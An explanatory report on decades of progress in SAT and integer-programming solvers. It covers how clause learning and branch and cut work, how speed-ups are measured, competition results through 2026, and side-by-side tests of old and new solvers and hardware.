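# Progress in SAT and integer-programming solvers, and what it implies about returns to research

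## What the solvers do and how their progress is measured

A SAT solver checks whether any choice of true and false values for the variables in a logical formula makes the formula true. A mixed-integer programming (MIP) solver finds the best plan that meets a set of linear constraints when some quantities must be whole numbers, such as the number of aircraft on a route. Engineers use SAT solvers to check chip designs and software. Airlines, railways and power companies use MIP solvers for planning and scheduling. Both search through combinations of choices, and each additional yes-or-no choice doubles the number of combinations.

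Since the early 1990s, researchers have kept public collections of test problems for these solvers and run competitions between them. These provide an unusually long record of how much research effort and faster computers improve this kind of search. Research may also be a search through a vast number of combinations, for example of design choices or steps in a proof. If so, the record may help show whether large increases in effort or computing power only slightly expand what research can find.

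### SAT and clause learning

SAT is short for Boolean satisfiability. Fichte, Le Berre and colleagues (2023), in *The Silent (R)evolution of SAT*, introduce it with a formula of three variables and four clauses. Each clause is a list of alternatives, at least one of which must hold, and all the clauses must hold together:

1. x₁ or x₂ or x₃
2. not x₁ or not x₂ or not x₃
3. not x₁ or x₂
4. x₂ or x₃

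Setting x₁ and x₂ to true and x₃ to false satisfies every clause. Clause 2 holds because x₃ is false, and the others hold because x₂ is true. Three variables allow only 2³ = 8 assignments, so a person can try them all. A hundred variables allow about 10³⁰, and the hardware-checking formulas that solvers took on around the year 2000 had tens of thousands of variables.

The assignments form a tree. At each node the solver picks a variable and takes one branch for true or the other for false. The older method, DPLL (after Davis, Putnam, Logemann and Loveland), goes down the tree until a clause fails, then returns to the last guess and tries the other value. The dominant method today, conflict-driven clause learning (CDCL), also records a new clause at each dead end.

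Suppose the four clauses above belong to a larger formula. The solver first guesses that x₃ is true. Clauses 1 and 4 now hold, and nothing else follows yet. The solver then guesses values for forty variables that do not occur in these four clauses, and after that guesses that x₁ is true. Clause 3 now has only one alternative left, so x₂ must be true. Inferring a variable's value this way is called unit propagation. But clause 2 fails when all three variables are true, so the solver has a conflict.

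The solver then traces the conflict to its causes. Clause 2 failed because x₁, x₂ and x₃ were all true, and x₂ was true only because x₁ was. So x₁ and x₃ can never be true together, and the solver adds a fifth clause, "not x₁ or not x₃". The forty guesses in between had no part in the conflict, so the solver drops them and returns to the point where only x₃ had a value. The new clause then immediately makes x₁ false.

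A DPLL solver would have undone only the last guess. Each time it later changed one of the forty variables, it could try x₁ = true again and run into the same failure, at worst once for each of the 2⁴⁰ (about a trillion) combinations. With the learned clause, the solver runs into the failure only once. In *Conflict-driven clause learning SAT solvers*, Marques-Silva, Lynce and Malik (2009) count clause learning among the most important shifts in the industrial use of SAT. In *GRASP*, which describes an early solver of this type, Marques-Silva and Sakallah assume that conflicts are inevitable and centre their method on analysing them.

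The new clause follows from clauses 2 and 3 by resolution, a rule that merges two clauses in which exactly one variable appears with opposite signs. When a formula has no solution, the solver's run amounts to a resolution proof that none exists. CDCL can reuse a clause it has derived, while DPLL has to derive it again in every branch, and Fichte and colleagues note that proofs with reuse can be exponentially shorter. Learned clauses take up memory, so modern solvers delete most of them after a while, using rules of thumb about which ones to keep. They also restart often from an empty assignment, keeping the learned clauses, and give priority to variables that took part in recent conflicts when guessing.

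### Integer programming and branch and cut

A workshop has eight hours of machine time and three possible orders. Order A takes five hours and earns 11, order B takes four hours and earns 7, and order C takes three hours and earns 5. Let a, b and c each equal 1 if the workshop accepts the corresponding order and 0 if it does not. The problem, a very small MIP, is to maximize 11a + 7b + 5c, subject to 5a + 4b + 3c ≤ 8. As before, there are eight combinations, and sixty orders would give about 10¹⁸.

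A MIP solver begins by dropping the whole-number requirement, which leaves a linear program (LP), a far easier problem. Khachiyan showed in 1979 that a computer can solve any LP in a number of steps that grows only polynomially with its size (Huang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026, *An overview of mathematical programming solvers*). In the workshop example, the LP solution is to accept all of A and three quarters of B, for earnings of 16.25. Nobody can deliver three quarters of an order, but 16.25 is an upper bound on what any real plan can earn.

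The solver now branches on the fractional variable, B. If it rejects B, the LP solution is A and C together, a feasible plan that fills the eight hours and earns 16. If it accepts B, four hours remain, the LP fills them with four fifths of A, and the total is 15.8. No plan that includes B can earn more than that, so the solver discards the branch. It has proved the plan of A and C optimal without checking most of the combinations. On large models, the discarded branches can contain nearly all of the tree. The gap is the distance between the best plan so far and the best remaining bound, and a gap of zero proves that the plan is optimal. Bixby (2015), in *Computational Progress in Linear and Mixed Integer Programming*, adds that in practice a good plan without the proof is often enough.

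Cuts can remove the need to branch. Orders A and B together take nine hours, so no whole-number plan can include both, and the solver can add the constraint a + b ≤ 1. This excludes the fractional solution with all of A and three quarters of B but keeps every feasible whole-number plan. Solving the LP with this cut gives A and C without any branching. Branch and cut, the dominant MIP method, uses both branching and cuts.

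Cuts can greatly reduce the number of nodes a solver has to search on real models. Bixby describes a supply-chain model on which the 1997 version of CPLEX, a commercial solver, searched 489,870 nodes of the tree, while the 2007 version added about 200 cuts and needed only 12 nodes. *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020* (Koch, Berthold and colleagues, 2022) compares old and new commercial solvers on 339 instances (an instance is one concrete model or formula). The old solvers finished two of them at the first node, and the new ones finished 25.

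Along with cuts, presolve routines and heuristics have contributed to solvers' progress. Presolve routines simplify the model before the search, and heuristics look for good plans early, so that the solver can discard more branches that cannot beat the best plan found. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) attributes progress to decades of small improvements across all of these parts. Koch and colleagues did not try to measure each part's contribution, partly because the parts interact. One simplification often makes another possible, and if a developer switches one part off, the others often make up some of the loss.

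### What worst-case hardness leaves open

Stephen Cook and Leonid Levin showed independently in the 1970s that SAT is NP-complete. A problem is in the class NP if a computer can quickly check a proposed solution. "Quickly" means that the number of steps grows like a fixed power of the problem's size, such as n² or n³, rather than exponentially. A problem in NP is NP-complete if a computer can also quickly translate every other problem in NP into it. A fast method for all SAT formulas would thus give a fast method for every problem in NP, but nobody has found one or proved that none exists. MIP is at least as hard as SAT, because any SAT clause can be written as a linear constraint on variables that are 1 for true and 0 for false. For example, "not x₁ or x₂" becomes (1 − x₁) + x₂ ≥ 1.

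This result concerns methods that must be fast on every possible formula, and it does not imply that any particular formula is hard. A formula with a million variables is trivial if x₁ appears as an alternative in every clause. The simplex method for LP is a less artificial case. It dates from 1947 and takes exponentially many steps on some specially built examples, yet it remains one of the two standard methods in commercial solvers.

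Researchers only partly understand why CDCL does so well on industrial formulas. According to Fichte and colleagues, the usual view is that these formulas contain hidden structure that the solver exploits without anyone specifying it. Researchers have found structural properties that correlate with short running times, but a formula with one of these properties is not guaranteed to be easy. The same solvers do badly on certain random formulas and on some from cryptography.

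Small instances can be hard too. Bixby shows a customer's model with only 51 variables on which a solver processed 32 million nodes over 1.4 days without improving either its best plan or its bound. An even smaller model shows the cause. It essentially asks for the largest x + y such that 2x + 2y ≤ 1, where x and y may be any whole numbers, positive or negative. The LP bound is ½. However often the solver branches, there is still a fractional solution worth ½ with larger values of x and y of opposite sign, so branch and bound never finishes. Presolve fixes this in one step by dividing the constraint by two, which gives x + y ≤ ½. Since x + y must be a whole number, it can be at most 0.

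### Measures of progress

The simplest measure of progress is the speed-up, which is the old solver's running time divided by the new solver's on the same instance. If both solvers run on the same machine, this ratio is the algorithmic speed-up. Averaging speed-ups across instances is harder, especially when one solver cannot finish some of them. The following running times are invented and given in seconds, with a time limit of 1,000 seconds.

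| Instance | Old solver | New solver P | New solver Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 40 | 20 | 5 |
| 3 | 80 | 40 | 10 |
| 4 | 640 | 10 | 640 |
| 5 | timeout | 50 | timeout |

How much better is P than the old solver?

| Measure | Old solver against P |
|---|---|
| Instances solved within the limit | 4 against 5 |
| Speed-up where both finish, geometric mean | 4 |
| Speed-up where both finish, arithmetic mean | 17 |
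| Speed-up where both finish, geometric mean, limit of 500 seconds | 1.6 |
| Speed-up on all five, timeout counted as 1,000 seconds, geometric mean | 5.5 |
| Ratio of PAR-2 scores | 22 |
| Ratio of PAR-10 scores | 86 |

On the four instances that both finish, the speed-ups are 1, 2, 2 and 64. Their arithmetic mean is about 17, nearly all of it from one instance. Their geometric mean, the fourth root of the product, is 4. Researchers generally prefer the geometric mean for ratios because a solver that is twice as fast on one instance and half as fast on another then has an average speed-up of 1. Koch and colleagues use a shifted version, which adds a small constant before averaging so that tiny differences on trivial instances have little effect.

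Restricting the comparison to instances that both solvers finish leaves out instance 5, on which P made the most important advance. The result also depends on the time limit. At 500 seconds the old solver no longer finishes instance 4, so the 64-fold speed-up on that instance is excluded and the geometric mean falls from 4 to 1.6. Leaving out easy instances instead raises the mean, from 4 to 6.3 if instance 1 is excluded.

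Counting a timeout as a finish at the time limit brings instance 5 back in, but it can understate the time the old solver needed, which might have been a week. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), which used solver progress as a point of comparison for machine learning, treats one widely quoted series of solver speed-ups as conservative for this reason. It also notes that the chief executive of Gurobi, a solver company, designed the benchmark and had an incentive to show large gains.

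A PAR score (penalized average running time) counts each unsolved instance as a fixed multiple of the time limit, twice the limit for PAR-2 and ten times for PAR-10. This is reasonable for ranking solvers under fixed rules, but a ratio of two PAR scores is not a speed-up. If the limit in the example were 10,000 seconds and the old solver still failed on instance 5, the ratio of PAR-10 scores would go from 86 to about 800 with the same solvers. Koch and colleagues found the same effect in real data. Comparing one group of old solvers with one group of new ones on a single benchmark set, they could obtain any factor from 37, with a one-hour limit and no penalty, to 8,125, with a 24-hour limit and a penalty of a hundred times the limit. They chose to report both the speed-up where both groups finish and the share of instances that only the new solvers can solve, which is more informative because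 a single score does not show which of the two has changed.

In the example, solver Q is faster than P on two instances, much slower on two, and equal on the fifth. A virtual best solver is a hypothetical solver that takes the fastest result on each instance, here 5, 5, 10, 10 and 50 seconds. Its geometric-mean speed-up over the old solver is 8, compared with 4 for P alone and 2.8 for Q alone. Koch and colleagues argue for this measure because a user with a particular model can pick whichever solver suits it. Around 2010, the three leading commercial solvers took about the same time on average, but their times on single instances differed by factors of up to 1,000. The measure assumes that the user knows in advance which solver to pick or has enough machines to run all of them at once.

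### Benchmark sets and competitions

For MIP the standard test set is MIPLIB, which companies and universities have built up since 1992. Hans Mittelmann of Arizona State University regularly compares solvers on it and on other sets. The SAT community held three competitions in the 1990s and has run one every year since 2002. Under the rules in SAT Competition's *Competition Tracks*, the 2026 main track uses 300 to 600 formulas, allows 5,000 seconds for each and ranks solvers by PAR-2. Solvers that AI systems have written or tuned compete for separate prizes. The PB26 competition, a related contest for pseudo-Boolean problems, switched its main ranking that year from the number of definitive answers to PAR-2.

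The scoring method affects how solvers rank. Froleyks, Heule and colleagues (2021) report in *SAT Competition 2020* that a solver that solved 248 formulas placed third, ahead of one that solved 250, because it was faster on many formulas. The best solver that year solved 264 of 400 formulas, and the virtual best solver solved 316.

Competitions also check the answers. A solver that reports a solution must print it. In the main track, a solver that reports that no solution exists must supply a proof, which a separate program verifies. In 2020 the organizers disqualified six solvers for false solutions and moved four to a lesser track for faulty proofs. To keep developers from preparing for known formulas, they required each entrant to submit 20 new ones, and discarded any new formula that MiniSat, a well-known older solver, could solve within ten minutes.

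MIP benchmarks change less often, which is a weakness because developers tune their programs on the public instances. Koch and colleagues concede that this may exaggerate the progress they measured. Huang and colleagues cite an experiment in which an old version of CPLEX reached top performance on the public benchmarks just by having its settings tuned to them. People also avoid formulations that current solvers cannot handle, so test sets miss those models.

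Because the SAT formulas change every year, results from different years are not comparable. The winner of the main track in 2026 solved 276 formulas, according to SAtRes' *Our FLoC 2026* (2026), a report from a research group that took part. That is twelve more than in 2020, but the formulas and machines were different, so the increase does not measure six years of progress. Measuring that requires running old and new solvers on the same instances, which is not always possible. When Koch and colleagues tried it with software about twenty years old, the old programs would not run on one of their newer systems.

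## Old and new SAT solvers run side by side

Two groups of researchers have revived SAT solvers from the 1990s and early 2000s and compared them with recent ones. In *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020) ran a few solvers on both an old and a new computer to separate the effect of better algorithms from that of better hardware. In *The SAT Museum*, Biere, Fleury and colleagues (2023) ran many more solvers on one type of computer to track progress from year to year.

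### The Time Leap Challenge

The Time Leap Challenge tested whether new solvers on a 1999 computer would solve more formulas than old solvers on a 2019 computer. The older machine had a Pentium III at 467 MHz, and the newer one had a Xeon at up to 3 GHz. On both machines, each solver had 900 seconds and 512 MB of memory for each of 200 formulas. All six solvers learn clauses. The new ones were Glucose (2016), CaDiCaL (2019) and MapleSat19, the winner of the 2019 competition, and the old ones were Grasp (1996), zChaff (2001) and siege (2003).

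A collection of formulas from the early 1990s was too easy, since Glucose solved nearly all of it in under a second, and many recent competition formulas were too large for the old computer. Fichte and colleagues settled on a sample from competitions in 2009 and 2012, mostly of medium difficulty. The comparison therefore leaves out the largest formulas, on which the old computer would have done worst.

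In the first version, the researchers did not check the solvers' answers, and some were wrong. On one formula that has no solution, zChaff reported a solution within 0.1 seconds without guessing any values, and Grasp made the same mistake. Biere and colleagues found these errors and called the experiment "bogus". In an extended version from 2021, Fichte and colleagues checked each yes-or-no answer and replaced Grasp and zChaff with Jerusat and Forklift, both from 2003. The table gives the average number of formulas solved, out of 200, for each group of three solvers.

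| Solvers | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Old solvers, first version | 53 | 80 |
| New solvers, first version | 94 | 191 |
| Old solvers, corrected version | 41 | 91 |
| New solvers, corrected version | 92 | 186 |

After a correction, new solvers on the old computer (92) and old solvers on the new computer (91) performed almost equally well, although Biere and colleagues had expected the correction to make the new solvers look much better. One reason is that Forklift solved 105 formulas on the new computer, more than any of the old solvers in the first version. On these formulas, about fifteen years of work on algorithms helped roughly as much as twenty years of hardware progress. The researchers tested only sequential solvers, so the hardware gain excludes any benefit from the extra cores in modern processors.

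Newer hardware and newer solvers together achieved more than the sum of their separate effects. In the corrected version, the new computer alone solved 50 more formulas and the new solvers alone solved 51 more, but both together solved 145 more. In the first version, the figures were 27, 41 and 138. So there is no single right way to divide the credit. In the corrected version, the algorithms account for 51 of the 145 additional formulas if they improve first, and for 95 if the hardware does. Anyone who uses this experiment to estimate the returns to research effort has to choose between such figures.

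Part of the extra gain may come from the choice of formulas. When most formulas are of medium difficulty, a first tenfold speed-up may bring only a few within the time limit, and a second may bring in many. Another likely cause is that developers tune new solvers to new machines. MapleSat19 solved 187 formulas on the 2019 computer but only 72 on the 1999 one, where Glucose solved 105. Fichte and colleagues had no firm explanation, but suspected MapleSat19's data structures, its rules for learning and restarting, and its tuning to modern hardware. The new solvers on the new computer solved 186 of the 200 formulas, which left little room for further gains, so the counts may understate the combined gain.

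A virtual best solver counts a formula as solved if any solver in a group solves it. By this measure, in the first version, the three new solvers on the old computer and the three old solvers on the new computer each solved 124 formulas. The tie suggests that the old solvers had more varied strengths, since their average was lower. But wrong answers especially distort this measure, because one false report from any of the three solvers is enough to count a formula as solved.

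Fichte and colleagues also ran solvers that Donald Knuth, a computer scientist, wrote in a uniform style to illustrate methods from different periods. Knuth's plain DPLL solver, which does not learn clauses, solved six formulas on the old computer and four on the new one. His CDCL solver solved 31 on the old computer and 98 on the new one. Twenty years of hardware progress thus did not help the older method but roughly tripled the number of formulas the newer one solved. However, when a preprocessing program simplified the formulas first, the DPLL solver went from 4 to 45.

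### The SAT Museum

Biere and colleagues collected almost all the winners of the main competitions since 2002, along with Grasp and Boehm1, which won the first competition in 1992. They asked the original developers for missing code, adapted it to modern compilers and fixed errors. After that, no two solvers gave contradictory answers. They ran every solver on the competition formulas of 2002, 2011, 2019, 2020, 2021 and 2022, using computers from 2016 and allowing 5,000 seconds per formula. On all six sets, recent solvers generally solved more formulas than older ones. Most years brought small gains, with larger jumps every three to five years.

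*30 Years of Faster and Faster SAT Solving*, a later talk by Biere, Fleury and colleagues (2024), gives exact counts and adds formulas, including 5,355 from a 2022 anniversary track that drew on two decades of competitions.

| Solver | 2004 set (324) | 2022 set (400) | 2023 set (400) | Anniversary set (5,355) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boehm1, 1992 | 9 | 14 | 51 | 831 |
| Grasp, 1997 | 5 | 7 | 15 | 795 |
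| Chaff, 2001 | – | 47 | 87 | 1,715 |
| zChaff, 2004 | 113 | 32 | 57 | 1,890 |
| SatELite-GTI, 2005 | 165 | 148 | 110 | 2,598 |
| MiniSat, 2008 | 210 | 190 | 141 | 3,027 |
| Glucose, 2011 | 246 | 191 | 165 | 3,214 |
| Lingeling, 2014 | 239 | 205 | 176 | 3,470 |
| MapleCOMSPS, 2016 | 247 | 237 | 181 | 3,570 |
| MapleLCM, 2019 | 255 | 245 | 203 | 3,703 |
| Kissat, 2020 | 264 | 276 | 220 | 3,886 |
| Kissat-MAB, 2021 | 264 | 284 | 223 | 3,953 |
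| Kissat-MAB-HyWalk, 2022 | 263 | 281 | 232 | 3,930 |
| SBVA-CaDiCaL, 2023 | 261 | 272 | 285 | 3,906 |

Progress was uneven on the 2022 set. The winners of 2016, 2017 and 2018 each solved 237 formulas, the 2019 winner solved 245, and Kissat solved 276 a year later.

On the anniversary set, the number of formulas solved rose by about 1,500 between 2001 and 2011 and by about 740 in the next ten years. Speed-ups did not necessarily become smaller, because the remaining formulas are harder and a count does not show how much faster a solver must be to solve the next one. On the 2004 set, the 2011 version of Glucose solved 246 of 324 formulas, and the best winner since then solved only 18 more. Kissat still cannot solve 60 of the formulas in that set within the time limit, even on a computer built twelve years after 2004.

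### Techniques behind the jumps

Chaff introduced two techniques that became standard. The first speeds up unit propagation. A clause can force a value only when all but one of its alternatives are false, so Chaff watches just two alternatives in each clause and ignores the clause until one of them becomes false. The second is a quick way to prioritize variables from recent conflicts. Grasp had instead picked values to satisfy as many clauses as possible, which took a lot of computation at every node.

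The next jump came around 2005, and Biere and colleagues attribute it to preprocessing. SatELite-GTI, which won that year by a wide margin, ran a preprocessor called SatELite before handing the formula to MiniSat. SatELite's main technique, bounded variable elimination, removes a variable by merging the clauses that contain it. Suppose x occurs only in these five clauses:

1. not x or a
2. not x or b
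3. not x or c
4. x or not a or not b
5. x or d

Merging each of the first three clauses with each of the last two gives six clauses without x. Two of them contain both a variable and its opposite, such as "a or not a or not b", so they always hold and the solver can drop them. Four remain: "a or d", "b or d", "c or d" and "c or not a or not b". The formula now has one fewer variable and one fewer clause. The solver eliminates a variable only if doing so does not increase the number of clauses. Biere and colleagues call this the most effective preprocessing technique available.

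Their own counts, however, suggest that preprocessing was only part of the advance. On the 2022 set, MiniSat's 2005 version solved 135 formulas without the SatELite preprocessor, against 77 for BerkMin, a leading solver of 2003. Adding SatELite raised MiniSat's total to 148 on that set but made no difference on the 2023 set. MiniSat also had other improvements, including a way to shorten learned clauses by deleting redundant alternatives.

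Several refinements of clause learning followed. RSat, the 2007 winner, restarted far more often and remembered each variable's last value, so restarts did not discard useful partial solutions. Glucose introduced a better way to choose which learned clauses to keep. It counts how many separate guesses led to the values of a clause's variables, and keeps the clauses with the lowest counts.

From 2009, winners such as PrecoSAT and Lingeling also used inprocessing, in which the solver interrupts its search from time to time to simplify the formula again. Clauses it has learned in the meantime can allow new simplifications. Simplification takes time away from the search, so the difficulty is deciding when to do it. In 2017 a winner also simplified the learned clauses themselves, using a technique called vivification. The solver assumes that a clause's alternatives are false, one after another.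 If this leads to a conflict before the last one, it can shorten the clause.

The third large jump came between 2016 and 2020, depending on the formulas. In 2016, MapleCOMSPS began to alternate between restarting rarely, which lets it build long assignments and helps it find solutions, and restarting often, which helps it prove that there are none. CaDiCaL and Kissat later added local search, which starts with a value for every variable and changes one value at a time to reduce the number of unsatisfied clauses. Local search cannot prove that a formula has no solution, but the CDCL search uses the best assignment found this way to choose which values to try first. Biere and colleagues attribute the jump to local search, regular changes in the preferred values, and more aggressive variable elimination.

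These attributions rest mainly on when each technique appeared. Biere and colleagues did not switch techniques off one at a time, and they left a full analysis of the causes to later work. They also observe that features often develop separately and work best once someone merges them.

### The dispute over stagnation

João Marques-Silva and Karem Sakallah, who developed Grasp, have both argued that SAT solving has seen no major performance breakthrough in nearly two decades, Marques-Silva in a 2019 talk and Sakallah in a 2023 seminar. Biere and colleagues created the Museum partly to refute this claim.

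SAT solvers have improved on competition formulas. On the same hardware, Chaff solved 47 formulas from the 2022 set and the 2019 winner solved 245. It is less clear whether any single step was a breakthrough. The number of solved formulas quadrupled from 47 to 190 between 2001 and 2008, but then took thirteen years to rise by another half, to 284. In *The Silent (R)evolution of SAT*, Fichte and colleagues describe a breakthrough around 2000 and continuous advance since.

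Biere and colleagues acknowledge a conflict of interest. Evidence of progress benefits them because all of them have organized or entered the competitions, and Armin Biere developed several of the winning solvers. They also note that developers test new solvers on formulas from earlier competitions. For example, the developers of the 2022 winner could use the 2021 formulas to improve it. That solver builds on the 2021 winner, which builds on Kissat.

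Training on past formulas cannot explain all of the improvement, though. Most formulas in the 2022 competition were new. Kissat's 2020 version and the 2021 winner both predate that competition, yet they solved 276 and 284 of its formulas, far more than the 2019 winner. Recent solvers also do better on the formulas of 2002, and it is unlikely that anyone tuned them to those.

The way the competitions choose formulas is a more serious problem. The 2025 SAT Competition required at least ten of each team's 20 new formulas to take MiniSat more than a minute but the team's own solver no more than an hour. Such a rule selects formulas on which new solvers beat MiniSat. Laurent Simon, a co-founder of the modern competitions, suggested that the 2011 formulas might show less progress because the organizers had chosen them differently, but Biere and colleagues found the same progress on them. On the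 2004 set, however, Kissat solved only 26% more formulas than MiniSat's 2008 version, compared with 45% more on the 2022 set. Selection may explain part of this difference, as may the smaller number of unsolved formulas in the older set.

The evidence for stagnation is strongest in incremental solving, where another program calls the solver many times on slightly different formulas and the solver keeps what it has learned between calls. Biere and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Stepan Kochemazov, Alexey Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, who compared the winners from 2016 to 2020 with MiniSat on MaxSAT problems, where the aim is to satisfy as many clauses as possible. The newer solvers improved on MiniSat in only two families of problems. One likely reason is that variable elimination is harder to use when a later call may bring back a variable the solver has removed. Simplification is also less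 likely to save more time than it takes when calls are short.

Results from other uses are mixed. In 2020 Bruno Dutertre tested solvers on bit-vector problems, which come from reasoning about computer arithmetic. Newer solvers beat MiniSat, but the ranking differed from the competition's. In a test that involved finding variables with the same value in every solution, CaDiCaL beat MiniSat by a large margin, even though the task also uses incremental calls. Users whose problems differ from competition formulas may therefore benefit much less from the progress made on those formulas.

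### Main-track winners from 2023 to 2026

*The Results of SAT Competition 2023* (Balyo, Heule and colleagues, 2023) reports that SBVA-CaDiCaL won the main track by solving 284 of 400 formulas, twelve more than the runner-up. It uses bounded variable addition, which reverses variable elimination. Suppose a formula contains six clauses that pair each of a, b and c with each of d and e: "a or d", "a or e", "b or d" and so on. Together they require that a, b and c are all true or that d and e are both true. With a new variable x, five clauses can express this: "not x or a", "not x or b", "not x or c", "x or d" and "x or e". The saving grows with the size of the pattern, so with a hundred variables on each side, 200 clauses replace 10,000.

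The technique was about a decade old, and the winners, Andrew Haberlandt and Harrison Green, used a version with a better rule for choosing between equally good replacements. In the Museum's tests, SBVA-CaDiCaL solved 53 more of the 2023 formulas than the previous year's winner, but nine fewer of the 2022 formulas. An unmodified CaDiCaL from 2019 solved 256 of the 2023 formulas, more than any of the winners from 2020 to 2022. Biere and colleagues therefore suspect that the 2023 set favoured certain methods, because many teams submitted the same kinds of hard combinatorial problems. The organizers found that the winner's own submissions had not affected its victory, but formulas from other teams could still have favoured its technique.

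A new version of Kissat won the 2024 SAT Competition by solving 306 of 400 formulas, 16 more than the runner-up, and ranked first on both satisfiable and unsatisfiable formulas (Heule, Iser and colleagues, *The Results of SAT Competition 2024*, 2024). Its closest competitors descended from earlier versions of the same program (University of Freiburg, *SAT Competition 2024 Medals*). Another descendant, AE-Kissat-MAB, won in 2025 with 327 of 400 (Codel, Fazekas and colleagues, *The Results of SAT Competition 2025*, 2025). Its advantage came from satisfiable formulas, of which it solved ten more than the runner-up, and it did not reach the top three on unsatisfiable ones.

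The open code lets a small team easily try a single new idea on top of decades of accumulated work. It also means many entries share most of their code, so there are fewer independent approaches than teams. In 2026 Biere received an award for open-source solvers that many winners were based on, according to the University of Freiburg's *FLoC 2026 Olympics Medals*.

SAtRes reports that satsuma-iter+kissat won in 2026. It solved 276 formulas, compared with 327 for the 2025 winner, but the formulas and machines had changed again, so the drop does not mean that solvers got worse. In 2025 the organizers knew the answers to only 338 of the 400 formulas, so that year's winner had solved nearly all of those that anyone had solved.

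The winner combines Kissat with Satsuma, a tool for symmetry breaking. A formula has a symmetry if exchanging some of its variables leaves it unchanged. Suppose a formula encodes the problem of putting eleven pigeons into ten holes, with at most one pigeon in each. After ruling out every arrangement with the first pigeon in hole 1, an ordinary solver has to start again with hole 2, although the holes are interchangeable. In *Orbitopal Fixing in SAT*, Anders, Codel and Heule (2026) describe this as a remaining weakness of SAT solvers in general and adapt a technique from integer programming to address it.

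A symmetry-breaking tool adds clauses that exclude redundant cases but keep at least one solution if any exists. In the example, it can require the first pigeon to go into hole 1. The other nine holes are interchangeable, so it can require the second pigeon to go into hole 2, and so on. After ten steps the eleventh pigeon has no hole left, so there is no solution. Without such a technique, tuning would not be enough, because resolution proofs, the kind that CDCL produces, grow exponentially with the number of holes in pigeonhole formulas, as Armin Haken proved in 1985.

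Real formulas have symmetries too. In *Satsuma*, Anders, Brenner and Rattan (2026) mention circuit design as one source, and found that the symmetry-breaking tool of the same name made Kissat faster on competition formulas. Symmetry breaking had been slow to succeed in the competitions partly because its proofs were hard to check. In 2023 the organizers gave a special prize to BreakID-Kissat, a symmetry-breaking solver, in a ranking that counted formulas as solved even if the proof checker ran out of time. A 2025 entry that combined Satsuma with Kissat did not reach the top three.

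Older tools typically add long ordering constraints, which can greatly enlarge both the formula and the proof. The method in *Simplify, Order, Break, Repeat* (Anders, Codel and Heule, 2026) instead adds only clauses with one or two alternatives. These clauses allow further simplification, which can expose new symmetries for another round, as in the pigeon example. With CaDiCaL as the solver, the method improved the PAR-2 score by 22% on the 2025 competition formulas and by 12% on the much larger anniversary set.

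## Old and new integer-programming solvers run side by side

Most leading MIP solvers are commercial and closed-source, so much of the evidence about their progress comes from the companies that sell them. The earliest comparisons concern CPLEX. Koch and colleagues summarize several of these, then present their own comparison of solvers from multiple companies.

### Early comparisons of CPLEX versions

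Robert Bixby, who co-founded both CPLEX and its rival Gurobi, compared solver versions on LP models in 2002 and, with colleagues, on MIP models in 2004. Andrea Lodi (2010) and Tobias Achterberg and Roland Wunderling (2013) made similar comparisons for MIP. The last column of the table spreads each average speed-up (a geometric mean) evenly over the years between the two versions.

| Study | Versions compared | Models | Mean speed-up | Per year |
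|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bixby, LP only | 1997 and 2001 | 677 | 2.3 | 23% |
| Bixby and colleagues | 5.0 (1997) and 8.0 (2002) | 758 | 12 | 64% |
| Lodi | 1.2 (1991) and 11.0 (2007) | 1,734 | 67.9 | 30% |
| Achterberg and Wunderling | 8.0 (2002) and 12.5 (2012) | 2,928 | 4.7 | 17% |

The fastest gains came between 1997 and 2002. Bixby attributes the largest jump, in 1998, to a "theoretical backlog". Researchers had been publishing cutting-plane methods since the 1950s, but until 1998 commercial solvers relied mainly on plain branching. Part of the 1997–2002 speed-up therefore came from decades of earlier research, and comparing it only with the research effort of those years would overstate that effort's productivity.

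The averages also hide large differences between models. On models that took the 1997 version more than 27 hours, the mean speed-up was 528, compared with 12 across all models. On those that were hard for version 8.0, Achterberg and Wunderling found speed-ups of up to 78.6, compared with 4.7 overall. Such subsets favour the new version, since they include models on which the old one was merely unlucky. But the overall averages are too low, because the old version often ran out of time. In Achterberg and Wunderling's test, version 8.0 failed to finish 732 models within 10,000 seconds, while version 12.5 failed on 87.

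Speed-ups on single models can be even larger. One production-planning LP with 1.6 million variables took the 1988 version of CPLEX 29.8 days. According to Bixby, the 1997 version took 1.5 hours on the same computer and the 2003 version took 59 seconds, a total speed-up of 43,500 times. For LPs in general, the speed-up between 1997 and 2001 was only 2.3 times, as shown in the table, though it exceeded 20 times for models with more than 500,000 constraints.

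### Solvers of 2001 and 2020

Koch and colleagues compared an old and a new virtual best solver. For the old one, they took the fastest result from CPLEX 7.0 (2000) and Xpress 14.10 (2002). For the new one, they took the fastest from CPLEX 12.10 (2019), Gurobi 9.0 and Xpress 8.11 (both 2020). For LP, they added MOSEK to both and COPT, a newer commercial solver, to the new one. The vendors supplied the old versions, and one of the researchers worked for FICO, which sells Xpress.

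To isolate the effect of hardware, the researchers ran the same old software on an 870 MHz Pentium III and on a 2018 desktop processor, a Core i7-9700. On 33 LPs, the newer machine was 21 times faster on average, ranging from 16 to 47 times. They then solved 16 network-flow problems with a part of CPLEX that had apparently not changed since version 7. Old and new versions of it took the same number of steps and the same time on the same machine. On these problems the newer computer was 20 times faster, but only about ten times faster when other programs kept all its cores busy. Clock speed accounts for a factor of about five at most, so the rest must come from other improvements, such as faster memory and processors that do more in each cycle.

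Both groups of solvers ran on the newer machine to isolate the effect of algorithms, and the old ones had 24 hours per instance. On instances that both finished, the new solvers were about nine times faster for LPs and about 50 times faster for MIPs. Hardware became 20 times faster, so the total speedup was about 180 times for LPs and 1,000 times for MIPs. The 50-fold algorithmic speedup for MIPs over 20 years is about 22% a year.

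That factor is based on 105 of 339 MIP instances. The old solvers could not solve most of the others. Of the 240 instances in the MIPLIB 2017 benchmark set, 149 (62%) remained unsolved after every old solver had run for a full day on the modern machine. At least one new solver solved each of these within six hours, and 123 took less than ten minutes. Every new solver solved 105 of the 149, so the advance did not depend on a single program.

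For a few instances, the researchers also ran the old solvers on the old machine and the new solvers on the new machine, so the speed-ups in this table include the effect of the newer hardware.

| Instance | Seconds, old | Seconds, new | Speed-up | Nodes, old | Nodes, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nw04 | 54 | 1.62 | 33 | 131 | 24 |
| mas76 | 198 | 3.50 | 57 | 467,454 | 192,719 |
| air05 | 440 | 2.11 | 209 | 1,961 | 2,189 |
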